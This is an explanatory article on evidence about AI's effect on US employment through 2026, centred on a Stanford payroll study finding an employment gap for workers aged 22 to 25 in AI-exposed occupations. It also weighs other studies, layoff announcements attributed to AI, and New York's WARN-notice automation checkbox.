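The most detailed evidence that AI is affecting employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). The three Stanford researchers used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for employers of more than 26 million US workers. They followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. Payroll records show who was actually employed, and the sample is large enough to examine a single age group within particular occupations, which federal surveys do poorly.

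They ranked occupations by AI exposure, using ratings of how easily language models could automate each occupation's tasks, and divided the occupations into five groups. Software development and customer service are among the exposed occupations. They then compared employment in June 2026 with employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups ended at 89% of its starting level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%. This gap is the headline number. Nearly half of it reflects growth that did not occur, so it does not mean that one in five young workers in these jobs was laid off.

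Older workers in exposed jobs had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment grew by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% in the whole sample. The researchers found no evidence of widespread job losses.

The gap for young workers came from hiring, as hiring rates in highly exposed occupations and in others diverged. The rate at which young workers left their jobs, voluntarily or not, fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in others. If companies had been laying off young employees to replace them with AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen relative to the others. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study that found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in exposed jobs, so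 the question remains open.

Critics offered other explanations as soon as the first version appeared in August 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Rates rose steeply from 2022, and industries that depend on cheap borrowing may also employ many people in exposed jobs. The revised paper tests this and other explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table gives the change in employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth, in percentage points. The columns use two sets of firms, those with records since 2018 and the larger set with records since 2021.

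| Adjustment | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Work from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates look like a weak explanation for the gap. Accounting for them barely changes the result, and the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

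Education is a much more serious rival explanation. Adjusting for it removes half of the gap or more, and with all three adjustments neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. Exposed jobs tend to require degrees, so a general slump in demand for young graduates would produce much of the same pattern even without AI. But language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. If AI reduces demand for graduates for that reason, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. They found a similar divergence in jobs that don't require a degree, which supports the AI explanation but doesn't prove it.

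Pandemic overhiring, the best explanation for Amazon's layoffs, explains these data less well. If employers had hired too many young people in exposed jobs, young people's employment in those jobs should have been unusually high in late 2022 and then returned to normal. But by November 2022 it had already returned to roughly its pre-pandemic position relative to other jobs, and it then fell below that. The gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies and computer occupations. However, employment trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, so some of the later divergence may have older causes.

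The study's best evidence that AI affected employment comes from Anthropic's published data on whether users have its AI model, Claude, do a task for them or work with it on the task. Employment of young workers fell in occupations where users commonly have Claude do the task, but showed no such pattern where they commonly work with it. Interest rates wouldn't be expected to cause that difference.

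Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarize the revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They call their findings descriptive and say they can't yet determine how much of the employment gap for young workers AI caused. They note that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. The sample overrepresents ADP's larger clients, and the main analysis excludes firms that opened or closed during the period.

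### Other studies from 2026

A 14 October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Changes in the mix of occupations hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either.

The lab first published this kind of analysis in 2025 with Molly Kinder of Brookings, who also studies why companies blame AI for layoffs. Brookings reasoned that if AI were automating jobs at scale, fewer people would be working in the jobs most at risk. According to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*, the researchers sorted workers into high, medium and low exposure to AI and found that each group's share of workers had hardly changed. They also found no increase in AI exposure among the unemployed. The analysis is a good test for mass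 replacement but a weak one for a change limited to people in their early twenties.

In the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, Liu and Webber (2026) combined online job postings, which indicate hiring plans, with a Census Bureau survey of businesses' AI use. They found no reduction in postings among the industries or firms that had adopted AI most, and concluded that AI had not driven the national slowdown in postings "even modestly".

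Liu and Webber counted all of a firm's postings together, so a company that replaced ten junior postings with ten senior ones would show no change. They acknowledge that particular occupations could still be harmed. Postings also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

An effect of AI on employment should appear first among recent graduates, but two studies of them reach different results. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026. Unemployment among recent graduates was no higher than in earlier summers, and it hadn't risen significantly compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Adding people who wanted a job but weren't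 looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points without changing the conclusion.

A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that employment just after graduation fell by five percentage points among graduates of the most AI-exposed majors. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

The results conflict less than they appear to. A computer science graduate who ends up working in a shop has lost much income but isn't unemployed. The Census paper would record lower earnings, the Stanford study would record one fewer young programmer, and Fairlie and Wu would record no change. The five-point fall in employment is harder to reconcile with steady unemployment, though graduates who return to university, for example, are neither employed nor unemployed. The household survey also covers far fewer recent graduates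 than payroll or tax-based records do, so it could miss a moderate effect in a few majors.

Together, the studies indicate that large-scale replacement of workers by mid-2026 is very unlikely. A decline in hiring for entry-level jobs exposed to AI is well documented, and AI is a plausible cause of part of it.

### Lightcast's statement and New York's checkbox

Challenger's figures show that employers cited AI for 112,713 job cuts from January to July 2026, about 24% of the 477,033 they announced. In an October article whose headline said "the labor data isn't buying it", Human Resources Director contrasted Challenger's figures with Lightcast economist Elena Magrini's view that AI was not replacing workers en masse.

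The two firms made separate statements in the article, and Magrini's has no supporting figures. The Federal Reserve note is better evidence for her view, because Liu and Webber used Lightcast's own database of job postings. Her statement also does not contradict Challenger's count. Employers could have eliminated all 112,713 jobs because of AI without replacing workers en masse, since the country has about 1.7 million layoffs a month.

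Since March 2025, New York has required employers filing WARN notices to indicate with a checkbox whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that tick the box must name the technology. The state's rules cover layoffs of 250 or more full-time employees, or as few as 25 if they make up a third of the staff at a site, according to Gutstein and Uddin (2025).

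The National Law Review reported that after a little more than a year, over 160 companies had filed notices and none had ticked the box. In December 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no notice with the box ticked. Over much the same period, employers nationwide had attributed well over 100,000 announced cuts to AI.

AI may have contributed to none of the New York layoffs, but a result of zero is surprising because the wording is so broad that even a minor contribution from ordinary automation should count. More likely, companies answer differently depending on who is asking. Naming AI can please investors, but ticking a box on a government form brings no benefit and may attract questions from unions, journalists or lawyers. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox"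 without clear guidance on what counts.

The form also covers only technology that contributed to the layoffs. Meta said it was cutting staff to offset its investments, and a company in that position could reasonably leave the box empty if it believed no technology had taken over the work. The result is stronger evidence against claims that AI directly replaced workers than against the explanation that companies cut payroll to offset AI spending.

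Other states are adopting similar rules. Connecticut's took effect in October 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's in September, and it will apply from July 2027. It will require the state to publish a quarterly summary of job losses due to technology. If employers answer honestly, this data should be more informative than New York's, because Meta, Block and many other technology companies are based in California.

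### How announcements and national data can both be right

Even the largest layoff announcements are small compared with ordinary turnover. In March 2026, US employers laid off or dismissed 1.9 million people and hired 5.6 million, while another 3.2 million quit, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026). Challenger counted 60,620 announced job cuts that month, including 18,720 in technology. Those figures equal about 3% and 1% of the layoffs and dismissals.

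The cuts attributed to AI are also too small to change the national layoff rate much, even if every attribution were accurate and every job were in the United States. FRED's *Layoffs and Discharges* (2026), from the St. Louis Fed's data service, gives 21.2 million layoffs and discharges for 2025. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 0.7% of a normal year's layoffs. A stable national layoff rate therefore can't show that companies such as Block were wrong about their own cuts.

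Employment can also fall without layoffs. About 2.1% of US employees quit in October 2026. At that monthly rate, an occupation of 100,000 people would lose about 2,100 a month to quits. If employers replaced only three-quarters of them, the occupation would shrink by more than 500 people a month, or about 6% in a year. None of those losses would appear in the Challenger report. The Burning Glass report describes the missing white-collar workers similarly: "They're not being hired in the first place."

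Such changes barely move national averages when the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups of occupations in November 2022. An 11% fall in employment among the young workers in those occupations equals about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years in which total employment grew by 6%. The Yale analysis could easily show a stable labor market even while young programmers found it very hard to get a first job.

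The national hiring rate was only 3.4% in October, so weak hiring was making layoffs more harmful across the country, as it had in Seattle. This may be why technology layoffs caused so much alarm in a year when few Americans lost their jobs.

The labor market showed some signs of improvement by October. Irwin reports that job openings rose by 214,000 that month and that the openings rate, at 4.6%, was the highest since May 2024. Finance and insurance added 162,000 openings, and professional and business services added 108,000. AI seems especially able to do the work in both fields, so the increase counts against the view that it will soon reduce demand for workers there. But openings help job seekers only if employers fill them, and the hiring rate did not change that month.
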